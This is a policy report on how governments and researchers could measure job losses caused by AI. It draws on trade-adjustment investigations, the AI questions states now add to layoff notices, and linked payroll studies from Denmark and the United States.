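Solyndra, a Californian solar panel maker, closed its factory in 2011 and laid off about 1,100 people. Cheap foreign panels had driven down prices. The company had also bet on an expensive design that avoided silicon, and then the price of silicon collapsed. In November 2011 the Labor Department certified the workers for assistance. The law required only that trade be an important cause of the job losses, so the department did not have to decide whether Chinese competition or Solyndra's own strategy had done more damage. Under the 1962 rules, the workers would probably not have qualified for assistance.

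The department could also make serious mistakes. It turned down former employees of BMC Software, a Houston company, because it decided that they did not produce an "article" as the law required. After they sued, the department investigated again and certified them. In a 2006 ruling, the Court of International Trade treated the case as an extreme example of wider failings in how the department ran the programme. Other workers with equally good cases may not have known how to sue or been able to wait.

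The outcome also depended on which investigator got the case. The department assigned cases more or less at random, and some investigators approved petitions more often than others. The economist Benjamin Hyman used this variation in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) to compare workers who were approved partly because they had drawn a lenient investigator with similar workers who had drawn a strict one. He estimated that approval raised a worker's total earnings over the next ten years by about $50,000. At that rate, a wrongly rejected group of 100 workers would have lost about $5 million.

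Congress let the department's power to certify new groups expire on 1 July 2022, although workers it had already certified could still claim. In the same year, Gresser and Maag proposed reviving the programme and opening it to all displaced workers. The Progressive Policy Institute cites their estimate that this would help about a million workers a year at a cost of about $6 billion, or $6,000 each. Their plan would be fairer to someone who lost a job to software instead of imports. It would also remove the government's main reason for investigating why jobs were lost, since the cause would no longer affect who qualified.

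### What each method would find about AI

The two programmes suggested very different numbers of jobs lost to trade. Employers named import competition as the main reason for five mass layoffs in 2011, affecting 1,214 workers. Trade Adjustment Assistance certified tens of thousands of workers in a typical year. Its investigators also covered smaller layoffs, production that had moved abroad, and workers who had not yet lost their jobs, so the figures are not directly comparable. Even so, the gap is so wide that a count of main reasons probably misses most of the job losses in which trade was an important cause. The same could easily be true of AI, which is a reason for caution about the AI questions that some states now put on layoff notices.

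Investigating every large layoff would be expensive. If each case took 30 hours, 6,500 layoffs would keep about 94 investigators busy for a year. Findings under the trade programme did not cost employers money or show that they had broken a promise, and employers would resist harder if findings did either.

Investigators would need evidence as good as the customer surveys and import data. For work that companies buy from outside, they could run something very close to a customer survey. If a translation agency lays off half its staff, an investigator could ask its former clients whether they now use AI, have found a cheaper agency or have less to translate. The clients would have little reason to mislead the investigator, since their own jobs are not at stake.

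When the work is done inside a company, the customer that switched to AI is also the employer that cut the jobs, so an investigator has no independent buyer to ask. The investigator would have to use the company's own records, such as bills from AI suppliers, workloads before and after the change, and the business case managers wrote to request the money. The business case may be the most revealing, because it was meant to persuade a finance department rather than reassure a union. Few companies would hand it over voluntarily, so subpoena power would be important.

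Import data are harder to replace. Customs officials record the value of imported goods by product, so an investigator could check whether US imports of solar panels had risen. Nobody keeps a similar record of how many letters AI has drafted or calls it has answered. Adoption surveys measure how many firms use AI, but not how much work it does for them. Spending on AI is a poor substitute, because a company's bill can fall while it uses AI for more work.

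The rule about moving production abroad looks easier to adapt. An investigator would ask whether AI now does the work of the people who lost their jobs. That question can miss job losses caused by AI, because AI often takes over part of many jobs instead of the whole of a few. Suppose it takes over a fifth of the work of each of 100 benefits officers, and the office dismisses 20 of them. The other 80 take on the dismissed officers' claims. An investigator who asked only who now does that work would find 80 people and might wrongly conclude that AI had replaced nobody. The investigator should instead compare the staff hours that the whole office needed for the same number of claims before and after it adopted AI.

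A government could combine the two methods at moderate cost. State officials would ask every employer with a large layoff whether AI now does any of the work, as they once asked whether work had moved. Investigators with subpoena powers would then examine a random sample of the employers that said no. Suppose 6,000 employers said no, and investigators found that AI had been an important cause in 10 of the 200 cases they examined. That 5% rate would suggest about 300 unreported cases nationally, or roughly 160 to 540 allowing for sampling error. At 30 hours a case, three investigators could do the work in a year. The random checks would also give employers a reason to answer the first question honestly, but would still miss employers that shrink by leaving posts empty.

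## State layoff notices that ask about AI

Some American states now ask about AI on the notice that employers must file before a large layoff. New York began in March 2025, and over the next year no employer reported that AI or any other automation had contributed to its layoffs. Yet employers nationwide blamed AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced between January and November 2026, according to a private count. California has since written a more precise question into law, and a state official there can inspect an employer's records.

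### When an employer has to file

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers to give workers 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff, and to notify the state and local government. The thresholds are high, according to *SB 951* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that became California's new law. The Act covers employers with at least 100 full-time staff. They must give notice of a closure that affects 50 or more people. If the site stays open, they must give notice when they lay off 500 people within 30 days, or at least 50 who make up 33% of the site's full-time workforce.

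States can set lower thresholds than federal law. California's WARN law covers sites with 75 or more staff and requires notice whenever one of them lays off at least 50 people within 30 days. If a company laid off 300 of the 1,000 full-time staff at one site, California would require notice, but federal law would not, because 30% is below its threshold.

These notices are useful to an auditor because employers have to file them, and each one names the employer and arrives before the workers have left. The Census Bureau's survey of businesses has none of these advantages. But employers never have to file a notice if they make only small layoffs or shrink by not replacing people who leave.

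### New York's empty box

In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul told New York's labour department to collect more information from employers that file WARN notices. Since March 2025 the form has asked whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. If the employer ticks the box, the form asks for the name of the technology.

By May 2026, more than 160 companies had filed notices in New York and none had ticked the AI box, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). They gave reasons such as the economy, a lost contract, bankruptcy or a move. Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026), written in December, also reported that no notice had cited AI in the first year.

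This result doesn't rule out that automation sometimes contributes to layoffs. If it had contributed at one in 100 such companies, and all of them had answered honestly, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that none of 160 would tick the box. If the true rate were one in 20, the chance would be about one in 3,700. So either automation rarely contributes to mass layoffs in New York, or employers are leaving the box blank when they should tick it.

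They could do so without lying. The state changed the form but not the WARN law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. National Law Review adds that they may not know what counts as automation, or whether automation has to be the only cause of the layoffs. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

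### What Challenger counts

The much larger figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It counts the job cuts that American employers announce each month and sorts them by the employer's stated reason. Giella reports that employers cited AI for 21% of the cuts announced from January to November 2026. In the same months of 2025, employers cited AI for 54,694 cuts.

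The monthly figures are erratic. AI's share of announced cuts rose from 7% in January to 40% in May, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026). May's 38,579 cuts were more than a quarter of the total through November. Swings this large suggest that a few big announcements account for much of the count.

The *Challenger Report* covers the whole country, whereas the AI checkbox on New York's layoff notices covers one state. New York employers announced 5,334 of the 75,321 job cuts in November, or 7% (Blumenfeld, 2026).

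Challenger also counts planned job cuts. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. A company with such a plan may not lay anybody off for years, and if it shrinks by not replacing people who leave, it may never have to file a WARN notice. CME Group (2026) cautions that Challenger's count does not separate imminent layoffs from later ones.

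Employers can also mean different things when they cite AI. The California committee's analysis mentions a report that Meta planned layoffs partly to offset its spending on AI infrastructure. A company that dismisses people to pay for data centres has not replaced their work with AI, so it could cite AI in its announcement and truthfully leave New York's box blank.

New York's box covers both AI and what Challenger counts separately as "technological updates", a category that includes automation. This should have made ticks in New York more common. By July 2025 Challenger had attributed 10,375 of that year's cuts to AI and another 20,219 to technological updates, according to Fortune (2025).

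### Hiding AI's part, or exaggerating it

Differences in coverage and timing explain why the two figures don't match, but not fully why one is zero. Some employers may be hiding AI's role from the state, while others may be exaggerating it elsewhere.

Some companies have been frank with investors about AI's effect on jobs. Oracle wrote in its June 2026 annual filing that its use of AI "has resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce", according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). Oracle's headcount had fallen from 162,000 to 141,000 in a year, though the company did not attribute the whole fall to AI. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, credited AI when he cut its staff from about 10,000 to fewer than 6,000.

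Neither statement proves that a company misled New York, because the layoffs may have happened outside the state. To prove deception, an auditor would have to find a company that blamed AI for a layoff when it spoke to investors but left the box blank on its WARN notice for the same layoff. A company would have a clear motive to do this, since investors may be glad to hear that AI has cut the wage bill, while the notice goes to the workers losing their jobs and to local politicians.

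Some evidence also suggests that employers exaggerate AI's role. The California committee cites a Resume.org survey of 1,000 American hiring managers, in which 59% said they stressed AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". AI may still have been a real reason for some of those decisions.

In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data firm Lightcast, said the data did not show AI replacing workers en masse. This is a good answer to the most dramatic claims, but it does not show that Challenger's count is inflated. The 142,393 jobs Challenger counted are only about 0.1% of American employment, so the losses would be hard to see in national data even if AI had caused every one.

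Gallup found in June that only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason for their layoff. But workers often do not know why their employer cut jobs, and Gallup noted that AI can make a reorganisation possible without the employer mentioning it.

Challenger's totals are weak evidence of how companies choose their explanations for layoffs. The cuts blamed on AI more than doubled in a year while all announced cuts fell by 41%, which could suggest that employers were relabeling ordinary layoffs. But Blumenfeld reports that government cuts fell by 92%, which accounts for more than half of the overall fall.

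Employers probably both hide and exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, sometimes at the same company. An auditor should not treat New York's figure or Challenger's as a count of people AI displaced, because New York's reflects what employers will admit on a form and Challenger's reflects what they choose to announce.

### How California's question changed

California's legislature tried to get better answers by putting the question into the WARN law itself. State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced the bill, SB 951, in February 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September. Before passing it, legislators kept changing how large a part AI had to play in a layoff and whether employers had to report that they had stopped hiring.

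| Version | AI's part in the layoff | Layoffs covered | Must employers report halted hiring? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early drafts | "In whole or primarily" | 25 workers, or 25% of the workforce if fewer | Yes |
| Mid-May | "In whole" | 25 workers in 30 days | Yes |
| Late June | "In whole" | 50 workers in 30 days | Yes |
| July | "In whole or in substantial part" | Those already covered by California's WARN law | Yes |
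| Enacted | "In whole or in substantial part" | Those already covered by California's WARN law | No |

The law firm Ogletree Deakins described the bill's early test, but by the time the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 951* (2026) analysed the bill in June, AI had to be the whole cause of a layoff. That would have excused almost every employer, because a company that replaced 95 call handlers with a chatbot during a slump in sales could say that the slump had played a part.

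The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which opposed the bill, called this test nearly impossible to meet. It pointed out that none of the notices in New York had attributed layoffs solely to AI. New York had asked only whether technology contributed, and employers hadn't reported even that. The committee handling the bill in July agreed that AI was unlikely ever to be the sole cause of a layoff, and Reyes accepted the wider test, so the group's objection led the bill to cover more layoffs.

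The law does not define "substantial". If AI made 20 of 60 lost jobs unnecessary, an employer could argue that its role was substantial or that it was not. The Trade Act of 1974 was clearer because it specified that an important cause did not have to outweigh the others.

The duty to report halted hiring changed even more. The bill first required a report if AI was the direct and primary reason for the halt, then if it was the whole reason, and in July if it was a substantial reason. The July draft would have required public and private employers to tell the state how many posts they were leaving empty, even if some people still worked in the same occupation. The Assembly amended the bill twice more in August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB951* (2026), and the version it passed on 31 August no longer contained the duty.

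The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 951*, 2026) instead requires the state's Employment Development Department to report on AI and hiring by 1 January 2028. It defines halted hiring more broadly than any earlier draft, as a permanent halt that AI caused "in whole or in part", but employers do not have to report such halts. The department could meet its requirement by summarising existing research, because the law requires only "one or more" of four listed items.

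Layoff notices can miss many jobs lost to AI. If 30% of the staff at a 200-person call centre leave each year and none are replaced, about 69 will remain after three years. The call centre could cut the other 131 jobs because of AI without filing a notice.

The law requires much more in layoff notices than New York does. If AI or other automation is a substantial cause of the layoffs, the employer must write "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top. It must also give the number, occupations and locations of the jobs that automation is replacing, the functions it will take over, and the type of system. The department must publish a summary of these notices and a statewide summary every quarter.

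The enacted text has no start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new Californian laws. Giella gives July 2027. The department had warned legislators that it might not be able to change its computer systems by January.

*California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, by the employment law firm Littler, notes that the penalties stay the same. An employer that gives no notice can owe each worker up to 60 days' back pay and benefits, and may face a civil penalty of up to $500 a day. It is less clear what happens if an employer files on time but leaves out AI, because the daily penalty is for failing to give notice and the employer could argue that it gave notice.

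### Connecticut, Albany and Congress

Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut signed Public Act 26-15 in June 2026. Since October, the law has required employers to disclose in their WARN notices whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological change, according to Giella. New York asks a similar question, but Connecticut's statute requires employers to answer it. If employers in Connecticut start to report cuts connected to AI and those in New York still do not, the legal duty will be a likely reason.

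New York's legislature has passed a more ambitious bill, the AI Labor Information Act, which does not depend on layoffs at all. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), every publicly traded company doing business in the state, and every other business there with more than 50 employees, would report to the labour department by 1 March each year. It would have to estimate three numbers for the previous calendar year:

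- employees who were displaced or lost hours because of AI
- employees who were hired or gained hours because of AI
- posts that the business decided not to refill because of AI

AI would count as a cause if it was responsible "in full or in part". The department would then have 120 days to publish totals by industry, place and size of business.

The third estimate would fill the gap that California left. The first is less useful, because it combines people who lost their jobs with people who lost hours. A company that dismissed 100 employees could report the same number as one that cut an hour a week from each of 100 employees' schedules. The text also doesn't specify whether to count only jobs in New York. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of personnel, expects the law to cover most employers that operate in several states, including some with few staff in New York. The department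 could fix both problems when it designs the form.

The sponsors, Senator Michelle Hinchey and Assemblymember Harry Bronson, were still urging Hochul to sign the bill in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). It appears to have been awaiting her decision in early December, and she has until the end of the year. Clark's *Full list* (2026) reports that by 23 November she had acted on a batch of 61 bills and vetoed 21, including one that would have made generative AI systems warn users about errors. She had also approved at least five bills on condition that legislators change them next year, so the wording of this bill might change even if she signs it.

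If she signs, the first reports, covering 2026, will be due on 1 March 2027. Employers that waited for her decision would have about two months to reconstruct a year of hiring decisions.

Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (S. 3108) in 2025. It would require companies and federal agencies to report layoffs related to AI to the US Department of Labor, which would compile a public report. Steven Horsford, Sara Jacobs and James Moylan introduced a House version in June 2026, which Jacobs said would also produce data on hiring and retraining. Both bills were still pending in early December, and they will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027. Sonderling's department would be an awkward judge of what companies and agencies report, because he has made a forecast about job losses.

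### Cost and causation

The Business Council of New York State's *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* makes the employers' case against the AI Labor Information Act. The council calls the reports a severe burden and objects that the labour department could add further questions at any time. It also argues that employers cannot separate AI's effects from those of the economy or a routine reorganisation.

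The sponsors reply that New York needs regular data to decide where to spend money on retraining. That may justify the cost for a large company, but a business with 51 employees may have nobody able to produce a sensible estimate. The objection is weaker in California, where an employer planning a mass layoff already has to prepare a notice. California's Employment Development Department also expected to spend $1.8 million at the start and at least $400,000 a year after that on the version of SB 951 that legislators considered in May, which still included the notices of halted hiring.

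The objection about causation is harder to answer. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, told National Law Review that without a standard way of measuring, the totals could mislead legislators. For example, a company might cut 200 jobs, mainly because sales have fallen, but its managers might think it would have kept 40 of those people if it had not bought an AI system. One manager might report 200 employees displaced "in part" by AI, and another 40. Adding up thousands of such answers would produce a precise total with no clear meaning.

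This argument from employers has limits. Oracle told investors that AI had reduced its workforce, and a company that can make that judgement for shareholders can attempt it for a labour department. The state could also ask whether AI now does work that the dismissed staff used to do, which is easier to answer. California's question about job functions comes close to this.

David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, says that most AI tools make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and that New York's bill fails to distinguish the two. The distinction matters less than he suggests for counting lost jobs, because augmentation can also shrink a workforce and the bill rightly counts those losses. But the reports could not show whether AI had augmented the work of the people who stayed.

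Employers in both states also worry about disclosing trade secrets. California legislators partly addressed this concern. Earlier drafts required employers to name the AI supplier, and the May draft required them to justify using the system, but the enacted law requires them to disclose only the type of system. New York's department would publish totals rather than individual reports.

The penalties may affect how honestly companies report, as well as how much they pay. Hinchey's first version of the New York bill would have taxed companies that replaced workers with AI. She removed the tax because nobody could agree where the money should go, but it would also have given every company a reason to report that AI had replaced no workers.

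### Who could check an answer

| | New York's checkbox | California's SB 951 | AI Labor Information Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When employers answer | Before a mass layoff | Before a mass layoff | Every year |
| Posts left empty | No | No | Yes |
| Cuts in hours | No | No | Yes, but combined with job losses |
| What the public could use | The employer's notice | Summaries of notices and quarterly totals | Annual totals |
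| Means of checking an answer | None specific to the question | Inspection of records, or a lawsuit | None in the bill |

California offers the best chance of verifying an employer's answer. Its Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws, can examine an employer's books and records when investigating a possible breach of the WARN law. Workers and their unions can also sue employers that fail to give notice, and their lawyers could then ask a court for internal documents. Workers who receive a notice could often spot a false answer, because they know which of their tasks had been taken on by software. Commonwealth Bank's call handlers had that kind of knowledge when they disputed the bank's account of its voice bot.

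The May draft would have let anyone report an employer to the commissioner, provided they sent evidence such as the company's public statements or its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The enacted law has no such procedure, but after a year of notices, a journalist or researcher could list the companies that had told investors AI was reducing their Californian workforce and check how many had filed a notice with the required heading. If 50 companies had made such statements and laid off enough people to need a notice, but only ten had used the heading, the commissioner would have 40 cases worth investigating.

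Exaggeration of AI's role in a layoff would be harder to catch from public documents. The commissioner would need company records showing whether the system was in use before the layoff and performing the functions listed in the notice. A company that had only bought some software licences, and blamed AI for layoffs caused by a bad year, would have trouble producing such records.

New York's bill would allow fines of up to $500 a day for employers that do not report. An employer would have 90 days to comply after the state noticed, and if it did, the labour commissioner would have to waive or reduce the fine. The bill does not penalise careless estimates or give the state new power to inspect records. New York's department would therefore learn how many posts employers said they had left empty, but it might struggle to check the number. California's commissioner could check such a number,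 but employers there do not have to supply one.

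## Linked worker and employer records in Denmark and the United States

Surveys and layoff notices rely on employers to judge how AI affected their workforces. Economists don't need that judgement if they have records of who used AI and how many people worked at each workplace before and after. They use similar workers or workplaces without AI to estimate what would have happened without it. Researchers in Denmark found that chatbots had no effect on pay or hours by the end of 2024. A study of American payrolls through June 2026 found young workers falling behind in jobs exposed to AI, but it had no data on which employers used AI.

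### How Denmark joined a survey to its registers

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, studied 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including accountants, teachers, software developers and customer support staff. They worked with Statistics Denmark, the national statistical agency, which can reach every Dane through an official digital mailbox. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 people to take part, and about 25,000 at 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers.

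The survey asked people whether they used chatbots at work and whether their employer encouraged this, supplied a chatbot or offered training. Statistics Denmark had picked the invitees from its registers by disguised identity number, so the researchers could match each person's answers to their monthly pay, hours, occupation and workplace. Because the tax authorities compile these records for every job in the country, the researchers could also follow colleagues who never took the survey and people who had since left.

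They made two comparisons within the same occupation, one between workers who used chatbots and workers who did not, and the other between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and workplaces that did not. Employers' choices seem to have been fairly haphazard, which makes the second comparison more reliable. Characteristics such as a firm's age, size and productivity explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within an occupation.

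### Four numbers and an assumption

The method is called difference-in-differences because it compares the change in one group with the change in another. The example below uses invented figures for the average workplace.

| | Weekly paid hours, 2022 | Weekly paid hours, 2024 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workplaces that encourage AI | 1,000 | 1,040 | +4% |
| Other workplaces | 800 | 848 | +6% |

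The estimated effect of AI is a loss of 20 hours, or 1.9%, because workplaces with AI would have reached 1,060 hours if their hours had grown as fast as those at workplaces without it. This loss could have occurred without anyone's hours falling. It doesn't show up in the 2024 figures alone, where workplaces with AI have more work for people, or in the top row alone, where hours grew after AI arrived.

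The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups were growing at similar rates beforehand. Humlum and Vestergaard measured changes from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and looked for differences between the groups in the months before.

Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar people who did not use chatbots, but they had already earned more before chatbots existed. Without a check of earlier earnings, a vendor could advertise the 9% difference as a benefit of chatbots.

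### What the Danish data rule out

All the main estimates for pay and employment were close to zero. The last column below comes from the 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Outcome by the end of 2024 | Estimated effect | The data rule out effects larger than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earnings of people who use chatbots | About zero | 2% |
| Total hours at workplaces that encourage chatbots | About zero | 2% |
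| Share of staff aged 22 to 25 at those workplaces | About zero | A third of a percentage point |
| Monthly hiring and departures at those workplaces | About zero | 0.5% of employment |

A 2% effect would still matter. The 11 occupations account for about a fifth of all hours worked in Denmark, and 43% of the workers surveyed had employers that encouraged chatbot use. If each of those employers had cut hours by 2%, Denmark would have lost roughly one in every 600 hours of work, and the study might not have detected it.

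Workers in the comparison workplaces used AI too. Even where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had tried one at work, compared with 76% where the employer encouraged their use but offered no tools or training. The workplace estimates therefore compare workplaces with more AI use to workplaces with less. If any job losses were proportional to the share of staff who had used a chatbot, an upper limit of 2% on the loss from those extra 35 points would still allow a loss of almost 6% when a workplace goes from no users to all users.

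Workers did report benefits. Among chatbot users whose employers gave no support, 70% said they saved time, and 15% said they saved more than an hour on the days they used a chatbot. The share reporting savings of more than an hour was 19% where employers encouraged use, provided a company chatbot and offered training. About 85% of users said they used the saved time for other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took longer breaks.

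These savings were probably too small to change employment much. The ILO's *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), a review of studies from several countries, puts workers' reported savings at a few per cent of their hours. If a workplace saved 3% of its hours and its managers cut staff by the full amount, the job loss would be only slightly larger than the smallest the Danish study could detect. But small savings are not the whole explanation, because people who reported saving more than an hour a day also saw no change in their earnings relative to non-users.

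The survey also found new tasks, which an exposure score cannot measure. About 17% of users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new work because of them, compared with about 8% of users without employer support. Much of this work was checking AI output. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work, mostly dealing with their students' use of AI. This counts as task creation, but it is probably not what ministers mean by enabling workers' talents.

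### Young workers in American payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million Americans. The study followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that remained clients from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure score.

Total employment at these firms grew by 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. There was no sign of mass displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

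The gap came from hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs fell at least as much as the rate for other young workers. An auditor who counted only dismissals would have concluded that the position of those in exposed jobs was improving.

Young people in exposed jobs may happen to work for firms that are struggling for other reasons, so the researchers compared groups of workers inside the same firm in the same month. Suppose a company has 100 young staff in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. It loses a large contract, and the numbers fall to 80 and 90. The researchers would attribute the 10% fall in the second group to the company's troubles. The exposed group has still shrunk by 11% relative to the other (80 ÷ 90 = 0.89), and that difference might be due to AI.

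Earlier versions of the study led with estimates adjusted in this way, which showed a relative decline of 13% by July 2025 and 16% by September. The latest version leads with the unadjusted figure of 19%. The adjusted estimates still point to a decline among young workers, but their precision varies with the sample of firms. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that these estimates have become more sensitive to choices of method. This sensitivity weakens the study's answer to the objection about struggling firms, even though the unadjusted gap has grown.

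The study also tested the official claim's distinction between AI that replaces work and AI that helps with it. Anthropic publishes data on how people use its AI model, Claude, for different tasks. It labels a conversation as automation if the user mostly hands over the task, and as augmentation if the user is learning, refining a draft or checking work.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered automation, augmentation and total use together, occupations with more automation had lost more young workers. Each extra standard deviation of automation was associated with a fall of about 10% using Anthropic's data from March 2025, and 8% using later data. Augmentation had no clear link with young people's employment, but was associated with about 2% more employment among workers aged 41 to 49.

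This is some of the best evidence that the distinction matters for jobs, but it is indirect because the people using Claude don't necessarily work for ADP's clients. For example, a student who tells Claude to write a program may make programming look more automated without affecting any programmer's employer.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that researchers have blamed AI too quickly. Rankings of occupations by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Remote work could hurt beginners because managers find it harder to supervise and train them at a distance, which makes experienced people a safer choice.

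Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they tested AI exposure and remote work separately, a difference of two standard deviations between occupations on either measure predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025. When they included both at once, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms and regions that had advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer juniors than similar ones that had advertised fewer.

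In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The economist Joshua Mask found that remote work may be hurting new workers and saw no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026).

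Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied by adding Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work to the payroll analysis. The gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations narrowed only from 18 points to 15. Among jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, the exposed ones also did worse. When Brynjolfsson's team copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the young share of new hires.

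They suspect that the disagreement comes from differences in the data. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements, and defined junior workers by their role and work history instead of their age. Lambert and Schindler reissued their paper after the reply, in September 2026, and still called the verdict against AI premature. They do not claim to have ruled out large effects of AI, and their evidence covers only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

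Adjusting for education weakens the AI explanation more than adjusting for remote work does. When the payroll researchers accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap halved to 9, and the 95% confidence interval just included zero. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect, and the data cannot show which explanation is right.

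ADP's clients also may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large official household survey. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services but differ for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing much better than others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of the difference, but turning the 19% into a national count of lost jobs would still be unwise.

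### Why both studies could be right

| | Denmark | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence of AI | Workers say whether they use it and whether their employer encourages it | Exposure score for the occupation |
| Comparison | Users with non-users, and workplaces with other workplaces | More exposed occupations with less exposed ones |
| Last month of data | December 2024 | June 2026 |
| Main result | No effect on pay or hours above 2% | Young workers 19% behind in exposed jobs |

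Differences between the two countries probably explain little of the gap between the studies' results. Danish employers can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, and Danes use chatbots about as much. One study's focus on young people does not fully explain the gap either, because Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in several exposed Danish occupations.

They did not find a larger decline where employers had embraced chatbots. Young workers made up about 8% of employment in the occupations studied, and that share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Even if every workplace that encouraged chatbots had seen the largest decline compatible with the data, this would explain only 0.14 points, or less than a quarter of the fall. The rest must have another cause, or AI must be affecting employers that have not adopted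 it.

Expecting to adopt AI could lead firms to hire fewer people before they adopt it. Suppose two firms each usually hire ten graduates a year. One buys an AI system and hires eight. The other expects to buy one next year and also hires eight, to avoid taking on people it may not need. Difference-in-differences would show no effect of adoption, although AI had cut graduate hiring by a fifth at both firms. A comparison of exposed and less exposed occupations could detect the fall, but it would also include the effects of remote work and anything else that affects the same occupations.

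The Danish records end before AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, were in wide use. In the American payroll data, the gap widened by four points in the last 11 months alone. The Danish result is strong evidence about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, but much weaker evidence about the systems employers are buying now.

Other studies from 2026 have not settled the matter. In a paper published by the Census Bureau, Tucker found that early-career hiring fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that some of these trends may have started earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell furthest in the states that use Claude most. AI adoption could explain this, but those states differ from the rest in many other ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues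 also cite a study of California unemployment claims by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among graduates in exposed jobs.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) comes closer to linking AI and labour at individual firms. It tracks what thousands of companies spend on AI providers and on online marketplaces for contract workers. The data show both sides of a possible substitution at the same firm, but they cover only freelance work, which a company can stop buying without dismissing anyone.

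### What an auditor would need

An auditor would need to know which employers use AI and be able to find those employers in employment records. This is possible in Denmark because the same agency sent out the survey on AI use and holds the employment registers. In the United States, the payroll company ADP disguises each firm's identity before sharing its excellent employment records with researchers, so they cannot add information about AI use. A trusted body could match data on AI use to the payroll records before removing the firms' names. Goldschlag argues for supporting this kind of research on individual records because published totals make it much harder to isolate AI's effect.

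The parties to a commitment should also agree on the baseline before anyone sees the results. Young workers in exposed American jobs did unusually well during the pandemic. Their relative position has worsened by about 18 points since November 2022, but by about 30 since its peak in mid-2020.

They should also settle on one calculation. For July 2025, the payroll researchers have published a relative decline of 13% with the adjustment for firms and 15% without it. An industry that had promised to keep the decline below 14% would have kept its promise only with the adjustment. The first version of the Danish study ruled out average effects above 1%, according to FlowingData (2025), while the current version rules out those above 2%. Researchers should revise their work when they find a better method, but an employer should not be able to choose between versions.

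The records must cover hiring as well as departures, and include enough workplaces to detect the effect being studied. In the Danish data, the unexplained change in employment had a standard deviation of 0.56 on a logarithmic scale. A workplace one standard deviation below expectations had shrunk by 43% compared with similar ones, and a workplace one standard deviation above had grown by 75%. With that much variation, a 3% loss caused by AI cannot be detected at any single workplace.

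Auditors can detect small effects by averaging over many workplaces. The table shows roughly how many workplaces they would need for an 80% chance of detecting a 3% fall in employment, using a single before-and-after comparison and the usual 95% confidence level.

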